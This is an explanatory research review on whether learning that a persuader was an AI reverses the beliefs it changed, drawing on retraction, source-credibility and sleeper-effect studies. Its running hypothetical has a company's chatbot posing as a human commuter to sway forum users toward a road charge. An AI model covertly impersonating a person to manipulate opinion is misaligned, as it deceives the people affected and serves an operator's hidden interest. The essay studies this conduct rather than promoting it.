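Ines would have to believe the forum's moderators for their announcement to change anything. If she thinks they oppose the charge, she may suspect them of trying to discredit an opponent. An admission from the company that ran the chatbot might work better, since Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were more successful when they came from the source of the misinformation. Whether a person or a machine delivers the correction seems to matter less. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American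 Psychological Association, cites evidence that corrections worked equally well whether they appeared to come from an algorithm or from another user.

### When nothing remains

Some retractions work completely. Ecker and Rodricks told people that a student had slapped his girlfriend, then retracted it, and people's opinion of him recovered fully. Mickelberg and colleagues tested whether this was because the accusation had no connection to anything else people knew about the student. In three experiments, they described a man called John in 27 short statements. One statement was damaging, for example that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and another made it more believable, for example that he and his wife had seen a marriage therapist. After the damaging statement was retracted, people still held it against John in one experiment but discounted it completely in the other two.

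People may have given up the belief that John had an affair because they could go back to thinking of him as an ordinary man. A fire needs a cause, so a reader who stops blaming the flammable materials is left without an explanation. This can't be the full answer, because opinions of the fictional politicians in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues did not recover, although readers could have gone back to thinking of them as ordinary candidates. A scandal told as a story with pictures and quotations may give people more to remember than a single sentence about John.

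### What this predicts for a long conversation

None of these experiments involved a conversation, so what follows is inference. After an evening with the stranger, Ines has figures from other cities and the story about the commute. She also has thoughts of her own, because the stranger kept asking for them. Perhaps she wrote that with fewer cars on the road, her bus would get her to work on time. She worked this out from what she knows about her bus, and an announcement about the stranger will not mention it.

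Suppose that 4 of the 20 points she gained came from the commute story, 8 from the figures and 8 from her own reasoning. Learning that the stranger was a chatbot would remove the 4 points from the story, a reversal share of 0.2. If she also learned that the figures were invented, she would lose another 8, and the share would rise to 0.6. Real beliefs do not divide this neatly, and she may have thought of the bus only because the figures led her to expect less traffic. But the example shows why people might keep a good part of the change even after learning that the evidence was false.

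The conversation would have this effect only if it got her to argue for the charge. Many people instead defend their old view, and Tomaino's experiments suggest they do so more when they think they are talking to a person. Defending the old view gives them reasons to return to it. A chatbot that asks "What would a fair charge look like to you?" should therefore leave a more lasting belief than one that presents the same facts as a lecture, even if both change people's minds equally at first.

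Researchers could test this by completing the design of the firefighter experiment. After the conversation, some people would write down why the new view might be right, and others would write about something unrelated. Everyone would rate the belief again, and then some would be told that the persuader was an AI. If those who had explained the new view had a lower reversal share, explaining it would have made it harder to reverse, not just stronger to begin with.

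The model-updating account instead predicts that people who start with a settled opinion will revert more than people who had never thought about the subject and whose whole understanding of it came from the chatbot. Before she met the stranger, Ines had a complete view of the charge, which was that it would cost drivers money and change nothing. If she gives up the figures, she can return to that view, whereas the reader of the warehouse story is left with a gap. This difference would make it harder to generalise from the experiments by Gallegos and colleagues, which deliberately used policies on which few people have firm opinions.

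If retrieval is the problem, it should be worse when the news bears on many arguments. People can remember a retraction together with the one claim it concerns. But news about the persuader bears on everything it said, so Ines would have to recall it each time one of twenty arguments came to mind. She should then revert more when a questionnaire mentions the chatbot just before asking about the charge than when it doesn't mention the chatbot. Nearly all the studies of AI persuaders asked about the belief in a setting that reminded people of the chatbot, so they may overstate how far people revert in ordinary life.

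### Where the comparison fails

In all of these experiments, people learned that a claim was false or that their evidence was worthless. Anderson and colleagues used invented evidence because in most disagreements nobody can say how much a person ought to change her mind. If all the evidence behind a change was fictitious, most people would agree that the belief should return to where it was. Any remaining change then looks like a mistake, although Anderson and colleagues allowed for exceptions even in this case, and others have argued that continued influence can be rational.

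Learning that a persuader was a machine provides no such standard, because it does not show whether the claims were true. If Ines relied on the traffic figures and stays at 60 after an identity or intent disclosure, this is not continued influence, because nobody has retracted the figures.

The older research is therefore most useful as a rough upper limit on how much of a belief change is reversed when people learn that the persuader was an AI. If telling people that the evidence was false typically reverses only part of a belief, telling them that it came from an AI should normally reverse less, because the evidence still stands. But people who are angry at having been deceived could revise their beliefs more than the students in the firefighter experiments did, since those students had little reason to feel betrayed by two invented case studies.

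The exception is a personal story like the one about the commute, because learning that the persuader was an AI discredits it as much as learning that it was false. The research on retraction therefore applies directly, and it suggests that the story could still influence what Ines thinks the charge would do, particularly if it was the only explanation she had heard.

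## How discrediting a source works after the message

If Ines learns that a toll-camera company ran the stranger's account, how far she returns to her old belief should depend on how much of the new one she accepted on the stranger's word. She can still trust the parts she worked out for herself.

### Attacking the source and leaving the claim alone

Ecker and colleagues tested whether discrediting a source works without also correcting the claim. In their first experiment, 292 Americans each read five fictional news reports. In one report, a researcher called Dr Rivett announced that a drug for low blood pressure also relieved the symptoms of menopause. In one version of this report, nobody challenged her. In three others, a gynaecologist called the claim false, revealed that the drug's maker was secretly funding Dr Rivett, or did both. A fifth version never mentioned the drug.

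Everyone read one report in each version. After a one-minute word puzzle, they answered questions such as whether health insurance should cover the drug. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 10 for how much people relied on the claim. The last column is calculated from these scores, using the version that never mentioned the claim in place of a baseline.

| What people read | Reliance on the claim | Share of the claim's influence removed |
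|---|---|---|
| No claim | 4.11 | |
| Claim, unchallenged | 6.87 | 0 |
| Claim, source discredited | 5.17 | 0.62 |
| Claim, corrected | 4.62 | 0.82 |
| Claim, corrected and source discredited | 4.17 | 0.98 |

Discrediting Dr Rivett removed more than half of her influence. Correcting her claim removed more, and doing both left people's answers indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the claim. Studies in this area rarely find that influence is removed so completely. Ecker and colleagues point out that the claims were plausible, so even people who hadn't read them relied on them somewhat, which left less influence to remove.

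The discrediting message also ended with the gynaecologist telling readers to disregard Dr Rivett's claims about the drug, so some readers may simply have followed that advice. In the second experiment, the message only called the claims into question, but discrediting still removed more than half of their influence. The explicit advice is therefore probably not the main reason discrediting worked.

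The second experiment had 564 participants and included no corrections. Half read claims from people such as Dr Rivett, and half read the same claims from media outlets such as the invented *Frontier Magazine*. The discrediting message reported either a conflict of interest or a record of making false claims. Participants also rated how credible the source was and how much they would believe new claims from it, on scales from 0 to 10.

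| Source and charge | Share of influence removed | Fall in source's credibility | Fall in belief in its new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, conflict of interest | 0.56 | 2.30 | 1.26 |
| Person, poor track record | 0.70 | 2.97 | 1.76 |
| Outlet, conflict of interest | 0.63 | 1.84 | 1.19 |
| Outlet, poor track record | 0.58 | 2.00 | 1.26 |

Ecker and colleagues found that a poor track record did slightly more damage than a conflict of interest when the source was a person, and that there was no clear difference when it was an outlet. They had expected a conflict of interest to do more damage because it gives a specific reason for distrust. They suggest that people forgive outlets for some errors because outlets publish so much, by so many authors and under time pressure. People may be similarly lenient with a chatbot, which also produces a lot of text and is already expected by many users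 to make mistakes.

The same people rated the source and answered questions about the claim, so this experiment also adds to the evidence that opinions of a persuader change more than beliefs do. Ratings of the source's credibility fell by 1.8 to 3.0 points, while reliance on the claim fell by 1.4 to 1.9. Some of that difference is expected, since the message was about the source.

Discrediting a source has not always worked. Ecker and colleagues cite an experiment in which discrediting anti-vaccination campaigners did not reduce misperceptions about COVID-19, perhaps because participants already had firm opinions of such campaigners. In another experiment, a correction was equally effective whether people learned that the falsehood was deliberate or an honest mistake.

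The type of accusation also seems to matter. PsyPost (2018) describes two experiments by Barnes and colleagues in which 638 people read scientific claims with criticism of either the research or the researcher. Allegations of a conflict of interest or past misconduct lowered belief in the claim as much as criticism of the research did. Attacks on the researcher's competence, such as calling them sloppy, had no effect. People may assume that a careless scientist is still trying to get the right answer, but that one with a conflict of interest may not be.

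### Naming the source before or after the message

Ecker and colleagues always discredited the source after the claim, so they could not compare this with discrediting it beforehand. Greenberg and Miller made that comparison in the 1960s in *The Effects of Low Credible Sources on Message Acceptance*. They did the work for the American Office of Civil Defense, which had to address many people who might not trust it.

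In their fullest experiment, parents and teachers in Michigan listened to a taped radio interview in favour of building schools underground, where they could double as fallout shelters. The announcer identified the speaker as either a professor of nuclear research or a high-school pupil whose father hoped to build such schools. Some listeners heard this identification at the beginning and others at the end. The scale for attitudes to underground schools ran from 8 to 40, and people who heard no interview averaged 20.3.

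| Speaker | Identified before the interview | Identified after the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 30.4 | 27.7 |
| Pupil whose father had a financial interest | 21.3 | 28.0 |

The pupil persuaded almost nobody when listeners knew who he was from the start. When they found out at the end, he was as persuasive as the professor whom the announcer also identified late.

Nobody measured attitudes between the interview and the late identification, so we can't calculate what share of the attitude change was reversed. But in another of Greenberg and Miller's experiments, similar parents read the same arguments without any information about the source and averaged 27.1. The people who learned about the pupil late were at least as favourable, which suggests the news undid very little of the change.

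These results are less certain than they look in the table. Greenberg and Miller analysed only listeners who rated the speaker as intended, which left 27 of the 68 who had heard the interview. They made a similar selection in an experiment with journalism students, which left 33 of 95, with an average of 23.2 for late identification and 18.6 for early. In a third comparison, 71 students read an article by a publicist for natural foods, which said that brushing one's teeth could be harmful. Late identification again made the message more persuasive, and Greenberg and Miller reported a very clear effect (z = 2.57). But the average ranks they published imply a z of only about 1.4, which could easily be due to chance, so one of the figures must be wrong.

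Later experiments nevertheless support the general pattern. When people learn who the source is only after the message, the difference in persuasiveness between credible and less credible sources shrinks, often considerably. Late identification can also make a credible source less persuasive. The professor did a little worse when the announcer named him late, because listeners did not know during the interview that they were hearing an expert.

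Greenberg and Miller argue that learning who the source is early puts people on their guard, whereas people who learn it late have already been persuaded by the arguments. Research on warnings fits this explanation. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) cites an earlier review's conclusion that warnings of persuasive intent typically make people more resistant.

#### Why the two sets of experiments disagree

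Late discrediting removed more than half of a claim's influence in the experiments by Ecker and colleagues, but apparently almost none of the pupil's influence. One likely reason is that readers had only Dr Rivett's word that the drug worked, so once they distrusted her they had little reason to believe it. The pupil gave arguments for underground schools, which listeners could judge for themselves. Dr Rivett's critics also told readers to doubt her claim, whereas the radio announcer only said who the speaker was.

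A conversation with a chatbot usually contains both kinds of material. Discrediting the chatbot afterwards should therefore weaken what Ines believed because of the traffic figures more than what she worked out about her bus, even if the figures are true.

### How late doubt affects people's confidence in their own thoughts

Doubt about the source might still weaken beliefs that people reasoned their way to. Zakary Tormala, Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty argue that people judge their own thoughts as well as the message, and that learning about the source afterwards can change how they judge those thoughts. *Elaboration and Validation Processes* (Briñol and Petty, 2015) reviews their experiments.

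As people take in a message, strong arguments mostly produce favourable thoughts, such as "that would get me to work on time", while weak arguments produce unfavourable ones, such as "that would never work here". Later news about the source can't undo these thoughts, but people may now question whether they can trust thoughts based on such a source. If their confidence in the thoughts (called thought confidence) falls, they give them less weight when they next form an opinion. Briñol and Petty call this process self-validation.

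A simple formula captures the idea:

belief = baseline + thought confidence × pull of the thoughts

The pull is how far the thoughts would move the belief if the person trusted them completely. As an invented example, suppose the baseline is 40, and confidence is 0.9 if people learn that the source is reliable but 0.5 if they learn that it is not.

| Arguments | Pull of the thoughts | Belief if source proves reliable | Belief if source proves unreliable |
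|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | +20 | 58 | 50 |
| Weak | −20 | 22 | 30 |

An unreliable source persuades people less than a reliable one when the arguments are strong, but more when they are weak, because people now doubt their own objections. Someone who thought "that would never work here" may reason that the proposal was poorly described and could be better than it sounded.

In a 2006 study by Tormala, Briñol and Petty, people read strong or weak arguments for Confrin, an invented painkiller, and then learned that the text came from either a federal agency that researches medical products or a 14-year-old's school report. People who had read strong arguments liked Confrin more if the text came from the agency, while those who had read weak arguments liked it more if the text came from the 14-year-old.

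An earlier experiment supports the explanation more directly. People read strong arguments for phosphate detergents and then learned the source. Those told that it was a government consumer agency had more confidence in their thoughts, and relied on them more, than those told that it was a phosphate manufacturer. Confidence can change even without news about a source. In another study, people wrote down thoughts about the Mediterranean diet and then either threw the page away or kept it in a pocket or purse. The thoughts had less influence on the attitudes of those who threw the page away.

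#### What this means for a late reveal

If the account is right, the reveal could reduce Ines's confidence even in her own reasoning. She may think of her bus and then remember that she only thought of it because of a chatbot. In the example with strong arguments, a reveal that lowered her confidence from 0.9 to 0.5 would take her from 58 to 50, a reversal share of 0.44.

But loss of confidence alone can't produce overshoot. Even if her confidence fell to zero, she would only return to 40 under the formula. To fall below 40, she would need new thoughts against the charge, for example from a rebuttal or from wondering what the toll-camera company was trying to hide.

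The account also predicts that a reveal will shift the views of people who resisted the message. Suppose another forum member found the stranger's arguments so poor that his own support fell from 40 to 22. If the reveal makes him less confident in his objections, his support should rise again. An experiment would then show that support falls among persuaded people and rises among resisters, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Researchers would need a comparison group that had not heard the reveal to distinguish the two explanations. Because the shifts would offset each other, average support might barely change even if the reveal affected nearly all participants.

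### When the surprising effect should disappear

Briñol and Petty describe two conditions for self-validation. People must think carefully about the message, because otherwise they have few thoughts to doubt and little interest in doubting them. They must also learn about the source after the message. In a 2007 study, the source affected people's confidence in their thoughts only when both conditions held.

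People who pay little attention to a message tend to judge it by its source. In a 1981 experiment, students read about a new campus policy that would start either the next year, when it would affect them, or ten years later, when it would not. Students who would be affected responded to the quality of the arguments and ignored the source's credibility, while the others did the reverse. If the same applies when people learn about the source after the message, a person who skimmed a chatbot's messages could simply dismiss them as coming from an unreliable source. Someone who spent an evening arguing with it would react less predictably, depending on what she had thought during the conversation.

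What people are trying to judge also matters. In a 2013 experiment that Briñol and Petty describe, Clark and colleagues asked some participants to evaluate a proposal and others to evaluate its source. Participants judging the proposal had more confidence in their thoughts when the source was credible, whereas those judging the source had more confidence when its credibility matched the quality of its arguments. If they thought the arguments were weak and then learned that the source lacked credibility, they apparently felt they had been right.

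This is a problem for the surprising prediction, because revealing that the persuader was an AI makes people think about the persuader. A forum member who had found the stranger's arguments weak might conclude that he had seen through the AI, and become more confident in his objections. But participants in the 2013 experiment knew from the start what they would be judging, while a late reveal redirects people's attention after they have read everything.

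*Source Credibility and Persuasion* adds that people may want to defend their opinion when a message contradicts it. If the message's arguments are weak, a source with low credibility can then increase people's confidence in their own thoughts rather than reduce it. Confrin is a fictional painkiller, so participants in that experiment had no prior opinion to defend. Most AI persuaders in recent experiments argue against something people already believe, so discrediting them is less likely to weaken resistance to the message than the Confrin result suggests.

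These limits matter less for people whom the persuader convinced. They mostly had favourable thoughts, and news of a poor source conflicts with those thoughts whether they are judging the proposal or the persuader. The account therefore predicts at least some reversion if they see the news as a reason for doubt and stop to reconsider. Without a prompt to reconsider, late news may have little effect, as in the experiment by Schaper and Bayen.

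### Distrust as a defence

People can also discredit a persuader themselves, by deciding that the persuader is biased or ignorant because they don't like where the argument is going. Psychologists call this source derogation, and it lets people resist persuasion without answering the argument. They lose trust because they want to keep a belief, whereas when a third party discredits a source, people lose trust first and may then change their belief.

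Ratings alone, such as the neutrality ratings in the COVID-19 experiment by Ballot and colleagues, may not show whether distrust or resistance came first.

There is little firm evidence about when people defend themselves this way. According to one theory, the more a political identity matters to someone, the more a message criticising part of it threatens them and motivates them to resist. But *Oneness and Climate Reasoning Bias* (2026) notes that studies have not consistently linked this kind of personal involvement to biased reasoning. A strong identity therefore does not reliably predict who will try to discredit the source.

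People also seem reluctant to think badly of a source unless they have a motive to. In Greenberg and Miller's first experiment, parents read that the text about underground schools came from a sales brochure by men facing an indictment for unethical business practices. A third of the parents still rated the source as quite trustworthy. Greenberg and Miller suspected that they were following a social norm of giving strangers the benefit of the doubt. Few of these parents probably had strong feelings about underground schools, so they had little reason to attack the source.

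Learning only after the message that the persuader was an AI could make the source much easier to discredit. Before the announcement, Ines would have had to call a polite fellow commuter a liar to dismiss his arguments. Afterwards she can say they came from a company's chatbot, and most people would find that reasonable.

But she may not want to dismiss the arguments. If she has spent the week telling friends that the charge is a good idea, she has a new opinion to defend, and the announcement threatens it. She might then discredit the moderators instead of the stranger, for instance by deciding that they always opposed the charge. The same defensiveness could lead people to return to an old belief if they still feel attached to it, or to keep the new one if they have come to see it as their own.

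Researchers could test for derogation by having a chatbot argue for the charge to both supporters and opponents, then giving everyone the same news about its sponsor. If people respond only to the news, trust in the chatbot should fall by about the same amount in both groups. A larger fall among opponents would suggest that they were using the news to protect their view. The researchers would also need to measure trust before the news, since opponents would probably trust the chatbot less from the start.

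### Does "it was a machine" discredit anything?

Almost everyone would see secret funding as a reason for distrust, but people disagree about what it means that a persuader was a machine. Some see AI as biased or as a tool of whoever runs it, while others see it as well informed and impartial. Learning that the persuader was an AI could therefore lower one person's confidence in their thoughts and raise another's. The predictions below combine self-validation with what Barnes and colleagues found about different accusations. No experiment has tested these predictions by revealing the source's identity after the message.

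| What a person thinks of AI | How she might take the news | Predicted effect on the changed belief |
|---|---|---|
| It is biased or serves its operator | As a conflict of interest | Partial reversion |
| It makes careless mistakes | As a charge of incompetence | Little reversion |
| It is expert and impartial | As a recommendation | Persistence or hardening |
| It is neither better nor worse than a person | As irrelevant | Persistence |

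The prediction for careless mistakes is the least certain. Barnes and colleagues found that doubts about competence did not matter, but Ecker and colleagues found that a record of false claims did. Perhaps people forgive sloppiness until they hear that it has led to falsehoods. If so, learning that the persuader was a chatbot might lead people to drop the belief if they think chatbots constantly make things up, but not if they think chatbots are only occasionally wrong.

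The effect should also depend on whom people thought they were talking to. Someone who thought her partner was a traffic engineer no longer has an expert's word for the claims once she learns it was an AI. Ines thought she was talking to an ordinary commuter, and she might well consider a chatbot better informed about traffic. She would stop believing the story about his commute but could become more confident in the figures.

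*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, from Tech Policy Press, describes an experiment in which participants had a short conversation with ChatGPT about a false or unsupported belief. The researchers told each participant at the start that their partner was ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. What participants were told did not appear to affect how much they were persuaded. If people had generally considered a machine much more or much less credible than a layperson, a difference should have appeared. The experiment did not test what happens when people learn after the conversation that a supposed layperson was ChatGPT.

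Opposite reactions can also cancel out in the average. Suppose that everyone in a group gained 20 points from a conversation. When they learn that they were talking to a chatbot, the half who consider AI biased lose 8 points, and the half who consider it expert gain another 6. The average falls by only 1 point, a reversal share of 0.05, so it would seem that nobody had reacted. Gallegos and colleagues found that responses to the AI label differed by age, which hints at differences of this kind.

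People's ideas about machines might affect some of their thoughts more than others. In two experiments that Briñol and Petty describe, people read about a person and only afterwards received a description that brought a stereotype to mind. Those who had thought carefully became more confident in thoughts that fitted the stereotype than in thoughts that did not. Similarly, learning that the stranger was a chatbot might make Ines more confident in the thought "he really knows the numbers" and less confident in the thought "he understands what my mornings are like". She could become more convinced that the charge reduces traffic and less convinced that it is fair to commuters, and a single rating of her support would not show either change.

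When a chatbot has posed as a human, people who learn that it was an AI also learn that they were lied to, which is a reason for distrust whatever they think of AI. The lie resembles the misconduct in the experiments by Barnes and colleagues.

To separate these effects, researchers could ask people what they think of AI some days before the conversation, so that the persuasion doesn't influence their answers. After the conversation, they could reveal to some participants that a chatbot had posed as a person, and to others that a person had posed as someone else, such as a campaigner pretending to be a commuter. If both groups returned to their earlier beliefs equally, whatever they thought of AI, the lie would be the likely cause. If people who distrust AI reverted more than the others only after learning about the chatbot, the fact that the persuader was a machine would have discredited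 it for them.

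## What time does to the belief and to the doubt

Most experiments measure the effect of learning that the persuader was an AI within minutes. If Ines's city holds a vote on the charge, she may vote weeks after the moderators' announcement. By then she will have forgotten some of the stranger's arguments, and perhaps some of her reasons for distrusting them. If the doubt fades faster than the arguments, part of the new belief could return. Psychologists call it the sleeper effect when a message from a distrusted source gains influence over time.

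### Oppenheimer, Pravda and the atomic submarine

The psychologist Carl Hovland and two colleagues coined the term after studying American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film. The film's effect on their opinions was larger after nine weeks than after five days, possibly because the soldiers at first discounted the film as propaganda, then remembered its content but not where it came from.

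Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested this idea with Yale students. Each student read four articles, with the source named at the end of each. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine came either from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later.

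The table shows the percentage of cases in which students had moved towards the article's position, minus the percentage in which they had moved away from it. The four-week figures are calculated from the published changes.

| Source | Immediately after reading | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 23.0 | 12.3 |
| Distrusted | 6.6 | 14.0 |

The source made a large difference at first and almost none a month later. This change was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The rise for distrusted sources is less certain, because only 61 students attended all three sessions and there was no control group to show whether opinions would have drifted without any reading.

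### Forgetting the source or losing the link

Suppose that a month after the announcement Ines again finds the traffic figures convincing. She may have forgotten that they came from a chatbot, or she may remember it when asked but not when she thinks about the charge. In the second case she has lost only the link between the message and its source. Psychologists call this loss dissociation.

Hovland and his colleagues had first proposed that people forget the source, but after the Yale results, Hovland and Weiss favoured dissociation, in which people remember the source but are less likely to connect it with the message. After four weeks, most students could still name the sources. Recall was lowest among students who had initially disagreed with a distrusted source, but even in this group 55 per cent could name it, down from 93 per cent immediately after reading.

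The difference matters to anyone who wants the effect of a reveal to last. If Ines has only stopped connecting the argument with the stranger, mentioning the stranger just before she votes should bring back her doubt. If she has forgotten that the stranger was an AI, somebody will have to tell her again. Hovland and Weiss were already running an experiment to test whether reminding people of the source removes the sleeper effect.

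### Why the order matters

Later researchers often failed to find a rise in persuasion. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 17 experiments on what produces one. In the first 16, people read short messages about products or policies on a screen, with information about the source before, beside or after each message. Persuasion tended to rise slightly with time when the information came after the message, but did not rise reliably when it came before or beside it.

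The clearest result came from the last experiment, which repeated a successful earlier experiment by Charles Gruder and colleagues. Students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week and underlined its main points. Some then read an editor's note saying that new research had shown the article's conclusion to be false, and rated how trustworthy the author was. Right after this, their opinions were close to those of students who had not read the article.

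Six weeks later, interviewers phoned the students for what they called a "University Interest Survey". Students who had read the note after the article now agreed with the article more than they had at first, but those who had read the note before the article did not. Only 8.4 per cent could correctly recall what the note had said.

Dissociation does not easily explain why the order should matter, since a link could weaken whichever came first. Pratkanis and colleagues proposed an alternative called differential decay. It treats the article and the note as two opposing messages:

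change from baseline = remaining influence of the message − remaining influence of the doubt

The article's influence and the doubt raised by the note both fade, but whichever came second fades faster. If the note comes second and the two are about equal at first, they cancel out, and the article's influence reappears as the doubt fades. Under this account, people may still remember the note but no longer give it any weight. When the note comes first, it works like any other advance warning. The article persuades people less, and the doubt becomes part of how they remember it.

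### When belief rises and when it only falls more slowly

In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. On average, persuasion by trusted sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations between the first and second measurements, while persuasion by distrusted sources rose by 0.08. But opinions also rose by 0.08 among people who had received no message, so the distrusted sources had only kept their influence better than the trusted ones, not gained any. This is called a relative sleeper effect. In an absolute sleeper effect, belief rises more than it does among people who received no message.

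Kumkale and Albarracín found an absolute effect of about 0.25 standard deviations under two conditions. People had to be able and motivated to think about the message, for instance because the topic mattered to them, and to learn the reason for distrust only afterwards. The rise was also larger when the doubt had cancelled more of the message's influence at first, since more influence could return as the doubt faded. The length of the delay made no clear difference, though it averaged only about 18 days.

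The type of doubt may also matter. Persuasion rose over time by 0.22 standard deviations after notes that called the message false, but by only 0.02 when people learned that the source was untrustworthy. Part of this difference was due to timing, since the notes always came after the message and the information about the source often came before it. When the source information came after the message, persuasion rose by 0.09, which could be due to chance.

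A late reveal about an AI meets the first condition by definition, and an evening of discussion probably meets the second. But an identity disclosure seems unlikely to cancel most of the persuasion, if the results of the experiments with advance labels carry over. Ines's support for the charge should therefore fall, but more slowly than support among people who never learned about the chatbot. An absolute sleeper effect, in which support rises over time, is more plausible after a brief notice that the claims were false, like the editor's note.

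Kumkale and Albarracín also distinguish the sleeper effect from the fading of a backlash, in which belief falls below the baseline and then returns to it. This distinction would matter in a follow-up to the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, in which belief ended 5.8 points below the baseline after the debriefing. If belief later rose by 5.8 points, the debriefing's extra effect would have worn off. Only a rise above the baseline would suggest that the false claims had regained influence.

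### How long the belief lasts if nobody reveals anything

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 had lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and that the reduction was just as large two months later. Newer studies show that AI persuasion is not this durable for every kind of belief.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested British adults' opinions on political issues. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared how well AI systems and humans, including champion debaters, persuaded people, and contacted those people again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. In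 a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, they could no longer detect the AI's effect after four and a half months.

Changes in moral judgements lasted better, though over a shorter period. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts they had rated harshly and a stricter view of acts they had rated mildly. Another chatbot discussed other scenarios with them without trying to persuade them. Forty-seven of them rated the scenarios again after 14 to 16 days.

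The evidence supports Teng and colleagues' conclusion that the effects persisted, but not their conclusion that the effects strengthened. On a nine-point scale, ratings of the acts that the chatbot had defended fell by 0.50 points immediately and by a total of 0.67 by the follow-up. Ratings of the comparison scenarios also fell, by 0.03 and 0.20 over the same periods. Subtracting these leaves an effect of 0.47 points both times. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, so regression to the mean could produce the same change. The researchers report that further checks ruled out this explanation, but the group is small.

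Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing and likeable, so Teng and colleagues infer that they did not notice the attempt to influence them. If so, these participants would be good candidates for a late reveal, because they would have had two weeks to get used to their new judgements without suspecting anything.

The table shows how much of the original effect remained in studies that allow the comparison.

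| Study | What the AI changed | Delay | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements, towards leniency | 14 to 16 days | 1.0 |
| Velez and colleagues | Views of social media | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political opinions | 1 month | 0.36 to 0.42 |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | About 1.0 |
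| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political opinions | 5 to 10 months | 0.15 |

Time alone can't explain these differences, because the changes in conspiracy beliefs held steady for longer than it took most of the change in political opinions to fade. One possible reason is that people keep hearing arguments about public policy in the news and from friends, which pull them back to their old views, whereas few people hear new arguments about the moon landings in an ordinary month. More general changes can also last. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an AI made people more intellectually humble, and the effect was the same size after 14 days.

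The form of the argument may matter as well. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025) describes conversations in which GPT-3.5 argued about legal kidney markets and free trade by appealing to consequences, moral duties or emotions, or by telling a story. Every approach changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted a week. At seven weeks only the stories still had an effect, although the researchers found some change at eighteen weeks when they pooled the results from all the approaches.

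Learning that the stranger was an AI discredits a personal story like the one about the commute. If stories last longest, there may be more persuasion left for that disclosure to undo after two months than the experiments with policy arguments suggest. The study also found that people who remembered the AI conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, whereas accurate memory of the argument made no difference. So Ines could keep her new view after forgetting the figures behind it. But being persuaded may make a conversation more memorable, and someone who remembers it vividly may also remember just as well who the stranger turned out to be.

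In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue against conspiracy theories about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points more than in groups that discussed an unrelated topic. One to two months later, the researchers asked about different events, so they measured whether scepticism had spread but not whether the drop in the original belief had lasted.

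The results were mixed. After the second attempt on Trump's life, people who had discussed the first with the AI had about half the odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden. Conversations about Kirk's killing had no measurable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later church shooting. They appeared to lower belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but that result was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for who returned for the follow-up. In a correlational analysis, 12 per cent of people's initial change carried over to beliefs about the church shooting and 19 per cent to the other theories.

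### A reveal at once, after a day and after a month

We can make predictions by combining differential decay with these durability figures. Suppose the stranger raised Ines's support by 20 points. Without a reveal, 18 points remain after a day, 8 after a month and 6 after two months. The one-month figure follows the political experiments, and the others are invented. Suppose also that the doubt created by a reveal removes half of whatever remains when she hears it, and that four fifths of this doubt fades over the following month.

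| When Ines learns the truth | Points above baseline just before | Just after | A month after the reveal | A month after the reveal, if she had never learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 20 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| After a day | 18 | 9 | 6.2 | 8 |
| After a month | 8 | 4 | 5.2 | 6 |

If Ines learns the truth at once, her support keeps falling over the next month, from 10 points above the baseline to 6, even though the reveal loses most of its effect. At first her support is 10 points lower than it would have been without the reveal, and a month later it is only 2 points lower.

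A day's delay makes almost no difference in this calculation. It could matter in practice if Ines remembers the announcement separately from the conversation, because the doubt might then come to mind less readily when she thinks about the charge. The evidence for this is weak. Pratkanis and colleagues found a sleeper effect in one experiment when they put other material between the message and its source, but not when they repeated that experiment almost exactly.

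If she learns a month later that the persuader was an AI, her support drops to 4 points above the baseline and then rises to 5.2, a small absolute sleeper effect. This happens because the belief change that survived the first month fades slowly, while the new doubt fades fast. The political experiments give some reason to expect the surviving change to fade slowly. If a belief change lost 60 per cent of its size every month, about 1 per cent would remain after five months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found about 15 per cent after five to ten months. However, this compares different experiments, and the rise in the example is too small for most studies to detect.

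The assumption that a reveal always removes half is doubtful for the longest delay. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when they come later, and after a month Ines may no longer know which of her thoughts came from the stranger. The reveal would then remove less than half. But if she has forgotten the figures and remembers only that a stranger convinced her, she can't defend her new view and could drop it altogether.

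The doubt might also last longer than the example assumes. People may talk for years about being fooled by a chatbot, whereas an editor's note about the working week is easy to forget. If the doubt after an immediate reveal did not fade, the subtraction would leave Ines at 8 − 10, or 2 points below her baseline. A result below baseline makes sense only if the doubt works as an argument against the charge. If it instead halves her confidence in her own thoughts, she would keep half of the remaining 8 points and end up 4 above baseline.

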